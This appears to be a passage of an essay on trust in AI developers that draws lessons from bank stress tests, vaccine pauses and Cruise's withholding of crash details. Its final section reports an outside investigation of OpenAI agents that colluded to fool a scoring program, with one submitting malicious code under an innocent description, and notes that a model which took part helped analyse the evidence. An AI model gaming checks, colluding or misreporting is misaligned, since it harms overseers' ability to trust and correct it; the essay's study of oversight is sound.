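The break-in also did not stop ChatGPT from growing by about a third between February and the autumn, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). This is weak evidence that people trusted OpenAI, because the company was offering more for free, including unlimited text chats (Asianet Newsable, *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6*).

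Trust in AI companies is low. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. In a survey by Bentley University and Gallup, 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly (Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*). In October, 64% thought AI was developing too fast (Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026)). People do seem to want independent checks. 86% told Quinnipiac they would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Respondents could say this without having to accept any actual delay, but a developer's own assurances are unlikely to persuade many of them.

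### The bank stress tests of 2009 and 2010

In early 2009 investors could not tell which large American banks would survive the financial crisis. The Federal Reserve and other regulators ran a *stress test*, which estimates how much a bank would lose if the economy got much worse, on the 19 largest banks. These held about two-thirds of the banking system's assets. The regulators published each bank's results on 7 May. If the economy did get much worse, the banks might lose $599 billion over two years. Ten of them needed more capital, including Bank of America, which needed $33.9 billion.

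The Treasury had already promised capital to any of these banks that could not raise it privately. Of the ten, only GMAC, a car-loan company, needed new government money.

European regulators also ran a test in 2009 but did not publish the results. They published the next one in July 2010.

| | United States, May 2009 | Europe, July 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks tested | 19 | 91 |
| Banks short of capital | 10 | 7 |
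| Total shortfall | $74.6 billion | €3.5 billion |
| Public money ready beforehand | The Treasury had promised capital for any tested bank | Mainly what each national government could afford |
| What followed | Nine of the ten banks raised enough privately | Two Irish banks that had passed needed more state support within months |

The European test was easier. It counted losses only on the government bonds that banks were trading, and banks planned to keep most of their bonds. Ireland's two largest banks passed, and four months later the Irish government had to ask for emergency loans. In 2011 the Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed the next European test and needed a rescue within three months. Investors learned from these cases that a pass was little evidence that a bank was sound.

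The American test cannot account for the whole recovery, because bank shares had been rising since March 2009 and the Federal Reserve was lending heavily. But regulators had told more than half the tested banks that they were short of capital, so investors had more reason to believe the good results. Similarly, President Roosevelt's assurances on the radio in 1933 were more credible because officials had kept thousands of banks shut.

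### Why a government that can pay can disclose more

European officials knew about the American success and still chose a weaker test. Faria-e-Castro, Martinez and Philippon (2017) offer an explanation in *Runs versus Lemons*. A "lemon" is a used car with hidden faults. If buyers can't spot the lemons, they offer only an average price, and owners of good cars refuse to sell. Something similar can happen when banks borrow.

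In the model, each bank knows whether its assets are strong or weak, but lenders don't. Each bank also needs a loan to pay for a worthwhile new project. The government chooses how accurately to reveal which banks are weak.

In an example with invented figures, 40 of 100 banks are strong and the rest are weak. A project costs £100 million and has a 50% chance of returning £250 million; otherwise it returns nothing. Its average return is £125 million, a gain of £25 million. Strong banks can always repay their loans, but weak ones can repay only if the project succeeds. The average chance of repayment is therefore 40% + (60% × 50%), or 70%, so lenders who cannot tell the banks apart must ask for about £143 million back. A strong bank won't pay £143 million for a project worth £125 million, so it doesn't borrow. When lenders realise that only weak banks will borrow, they ask for £200 million.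 Weak banks still borrow because their owners lose nothing more if the project fails.

Publishing every bank's condition lets the strong banks borrow cheaply. But depositors who would have stayed with a bank that had a 40% chance of being strong now withdraw their money from the weak ones. Those banks have to sell their assets at a loss and give up their projects.

| What the government does | Banks that invest | Expected gain from projects | Further cost |
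|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals nothing | 60 weak | £1.5 billion | None |
| Reveals everything, with no guarantee | 40 strong | £1 billion | Losses from runs on 60 banks |
| Reveals everything and guarantees deposits | All 100 | £2.5 billion | Expected payments of £300 million |

The last figure assumes that a weak bank is £10 million short of what it owes depositors whenever its project fails, so the expected payment is 60 × 50% × £10 million. The government has to raise this money through taxes, and the model assumes the economic damage from taxes grows with the square of the amount raised. A government with healthy finances can therefore reveal everything and cover the depositors' losses, but one that is nearly out of money may prefer to keep quiet.

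Faria-e-Castro and colleagues also conclude that the richer government may spend less on average. Once it has revealed which banks are strong, private lenders return and it may never need to rescue anyone, whereas a government that doesn't disclose this information may have to subsidise loans to keep credit available. This happens in the model when runs are rare but costly and the government wants to avoid the worst outcomes.

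The theory fits what happened next in Europe. After the eurozone set up stronger financial support, the European Central Bank ran a much tougher review in 2014 and found that 25 banks were short of capital, by about €25 billion in total. But a few tests on two continents cannot establish the theory. The theory also assumes that governments cannot force banks to raise capital, but American regulators more or less did so.

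An AI regulator could use the same basic idea, since publishing a bad test result is less disruptive if every hospital that relies on the model has a fallback and someone has agreed to cover the losses. The case for secrecy is weaker than it was for banks, because losing customers does not make a model less sound. Even so, a developer that expects every bad result to drive away customers and bring lawsuits has a reason to test less, so the support should be in place before testing starts.

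### What the vaccine pauses did to confidence

In mid-March 2021 Germany, France, Italy, Spain and several other countries paused AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine after reports of rare blood clots. On 18 March the European Medicines Agency concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks, and most of these countries resumed within days. YouGov polled people about the vaccine's safety in February and again just after the pauses.

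| Country | Called the vaccine unsafe after the pause | Change since February |
|---|---|---|
| France | 61% | +18 points |
| Germany | 55% | +15 points |
| Spain | 52% | +27 points |
| Italy | 43% | +27 points |

In Britain, which did not pause, 77% still thought the vaccine was safe. Britain differed in other ways too, since the vaccine was developed there, and French and German officials had already questioned how well it worked in older people. The reports of clots would have frightened some people even without a pause. Still, the European agency's reassurance did not restore confidence at once.

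It is hard to say how long the pauses themselves mattered. In April, European regulators confirmed a possible link with the clots, and many countries restricted the vaccine to older people. Denmark dropped it altogether, but Danes did not turn against vaccination in general. By September, more than 80% of those over 12 were fully vaccinated with other companies' vaccines.

The United States paused Johnson & Johnson's vaccine from 13 to 23 April 2021, after six cases of a rare clot among nearly seven million recipients. YouGov found that the share of Americans who considered it safe fell from 52% to 37%. Later that month the health research organisation KFF found that 46% were confident in its safety, compared with 69% for the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines. Yet the share of adults who had received a COVID-19 vaccine or wanted one as soon as possible rose from 61% in March to 64% in April. Critics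 of the pause noted that daily vaccinations began to fall at about the same time, but by then many of the people most eager to be vaccinated already had been.

Johnson & Johnson's vaccine never regained its standing. In December 2021 American health officials recommended the other vaccines over it, and in May 2022 they restricted its use because of the clots. The public's distrust therefore lasted at least a year, but by then the officials partly shared it.

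Confidence in a suspended product ought to fall if the product has a fault, so a fall does not show that the suspension was a mistake. It is more worrying if people also abandon similar products that nobody has reason to suspect, but there was little sign of that in the United States or Denmark.

Openness about faults has a similarly mixed effect. In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) gave more than 13,000 Danes and Americans different descriptions of a vaccine. Those who read a frank account of its drawbacks were less willing to take it but trusted the health authorities more. Vague reassurance reduced trust without making people more willing to take the vaccine. A developer that admits a fault may well lose customers at first, but more people may believe it the next time it says a model is safe.

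### What Cruise lost by withholding information

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet, because its software had not located her.

Cruise staff met officials from the California DMV the next day. The DMV says the staff showed a video that ended with the car's first stop and did not mention the dragging, which the DMV learned about from another agency. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because the company had misrepresented safety information.

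Lawyers whom Cruise hired to investigate concluded that staff had tried to play the full video, had trouble with their internet connection, and then failed to point out what officials might have missed. The lawyers blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and did not find that staff had set out to deceive the DMV. But staff knew about the dragging and could have described it in one sentence.

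Cruise stopped its driverless cars across the country within days. Its chief executive resigned in November, and the company cut about a quarter of its staff in December. In 2024 it agreed to pay $112,500 to California's utilities regulator, $1.5 million to the federal road safety agency and $500,000 to settle a criminal charge of filing a false report. The penalties totaled about $2.1 million, a trivial amount compared with the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on Cruise. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business and moved the remaining work into driver assistance for its own cars.

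The concealment was only one of the reasons. General Motors cited the cost of building up a taxi fleet and growing competition, and the accident would have damaged Cruise anyway. But the DMV could have dealt with a software fault by requiring a repair. Once the agency could not rely on what Cruise told it, it had no good way to judge whether a repair had worked. Losing a regulator's trust is a particular danger for AI developers, because outsiders depend so heavily on them for evidence.

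### Apologies, explanations and performance

Psychologists and roboticists have tested ways to restore trust after an automated system makes a mistake. Most of these experiments are short and take place in laboratories or online, so they are only a rough guide to how a pharmacist would feel after a year.

Seeing a computer program make mistakes can put people off using it, even when it is the better option. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let some participants watch a program make forecasts, including wrong ones. These participants were less likely to bet on the program than people who had not seen it perform, even if they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster.

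An apology can help restore trust if it is well timed. In *Timing Is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (2015), Robinette, Howard and Wagner had a robot guide people badly through a simulated building and then offer to guide them out in an emergency. An apology or a promise to do better had little effect straight after the mistake but worked when the robot gave it as people were deciding whether to follow. Repeated failures are harder to overcome. In *Three Strikes and You Are Out!* (2023), Esterwood and Robert tested apologies, denials, explanations and promises after a robot made several mistakes, and none fully restored trust.

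Explaining why a system makes mistakes can lead people to trust it more than they should. In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003), Dzindolet and colleagues asked people to spot camouflaged soldiers in photographs with help from an automated aid. People who saw the aid make mistakes tended to distrust it, unless the researchers had told them why it might err. Those who had been told trusted the aid and relied on it more, even when that trust was not deserved.

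In an emergency, some people may trust a robot without an explanation. Robinette and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, had a robot lead 26 people to a meeting room, then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. All 26 followed the robot towards an unfamiliar exit, including those who had just watched it lose its way.

Restoring trust in a system that is still unreliable can cause harm. Suppose the hospital's system makes 20 dangerous errors a month, and pharmacists who check every order catch 90% of them, so two reach patients. The developer then gives a moving apology and a clear explanation but doesn't repair the system. If the reassured pharmacists check only half the orders, they will catch nine of the 20 errors, and 11 will reach patients.

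Demonstrated performance is a better basis for trust because it gives people evidence about the system. Each week, the hospital could show staff how many errors the system made, including the embarrassing ones, alongside how many staff made without it. It could also add a few deliberately wrong orders to the queue, blocked from reaching the pharmacy shelves, and count how many the pharmacists catch. If they catch fewer as the system's reputation improves, they are trusting it too much.

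### Who can vouch for an AI system

Few hospitals can judge a frontier model themselves, so they need someone else to vouch for it. An endorsement is useful only if the reviewer would have refused it to an unsound system. For example, a system might have a 90% chance of being sound before review, and its reviewer might approve 95% of sound systems. If the reviewer also approves 80% of unsound systems, approval raises the chance that this system is sound only to about 91%. If the reviewer approves just 20% of unsound systems, approval raises it to about 98%.

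METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI safety, carried out the fullest outside examination of a misbehaving frontier system in 2026 when they investigated OpenAI's agents. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They took no fee, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000 at its usual prices.

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. They objected that this was incomplete, and OpenAI later added 1,196 more, covering agents that had used the main message board. To check that little was missing, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that their transcripts came from agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. A reviewer who can make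 this kind of check depends much less on the developer's honesty, though OpenAI still did the searching.

The investigation found that the agents were trying to fool the scoring program. Many people had assumed that they were trying to steal answers, as Forlini (2026) describes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in, although they recognised that it was outside their task. Some agents risked failing their own tests to gather information for the others. This behaviour is another reason to test copies of a model together as well as individually.

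OpenAI set the limits of the inquiry. It chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from the last week. The investigators agreed to answer seven questions and left out several that matter more for reopening:

- whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern
- how training had produced it
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs would work

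They also could not run the research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, so they could not test their explanations on it.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from the scope and terms of the work. It cut some details of how the research model was trained and used, and allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. The investigators stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. Forlini writes that OpenAI's own report did not include the exact prompt it had given the agents.

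The investigation had another weakness, which OpenAI had not imposed. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, analyse most of them. One of its summaries did not make clear that an agent had submitted malicious code under an innocent description. The investigators saw no sign that Sol had lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

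The investigators also acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again. They said this had influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions. On the forum LessWrong, one commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* argued that nobody should call such a report independent, since OpenAI could edit it and refuse access next time. Another pointed out that OpenAI had twice invited the investigators back when their data proved inadequate.

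The first reader goes too far in criticizing the analysis, which contains plenty that OpenAI would rather not publicize, but the criticism of the scope is fair. The report is good evidence of what the agents did in one week in July, but it provides almost none about whether OpenAI's systems were safe to run in September. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR itself had called for investigations that trace the cause and judge whether the developer's remedies would fix it, and acknowledged that these could take weeks or months.

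Other candidates have different weaknesses. An insurer has a reason to look hard because its own money is at risk, but a $50 million policy shows little about whether it would accept a loss of billions. Government testers may see more than METR did, but the administration can stop them from publishing. In the autumn of 2026 six leading AI companies agreed to work with "independent auditors", but CNA reports that the agreement sets no consequences for companies that don't comply. An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays can also lose the next contract if it finds too many problems.

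Aviation has a better arrangement. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, can demand evidence, choose its own questions and publish its findings without the manufacturer's permission. American law keeps the board's conclusions about the cause out of lawsuits for damages, so companies have less to fear from cooperating. A similar body for AI could have examined OpenAI's training and repairs as well as one week of transcripts. It still could not prove a model sound, and it would need a way to read millions of pages without relying on the model under investigation.

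Until such a body exists, the hospital can ask of any endorsement who chose the questions, what the reviewers could see, who could cut material from their report, and what the reviewers would lose if they were wrong.
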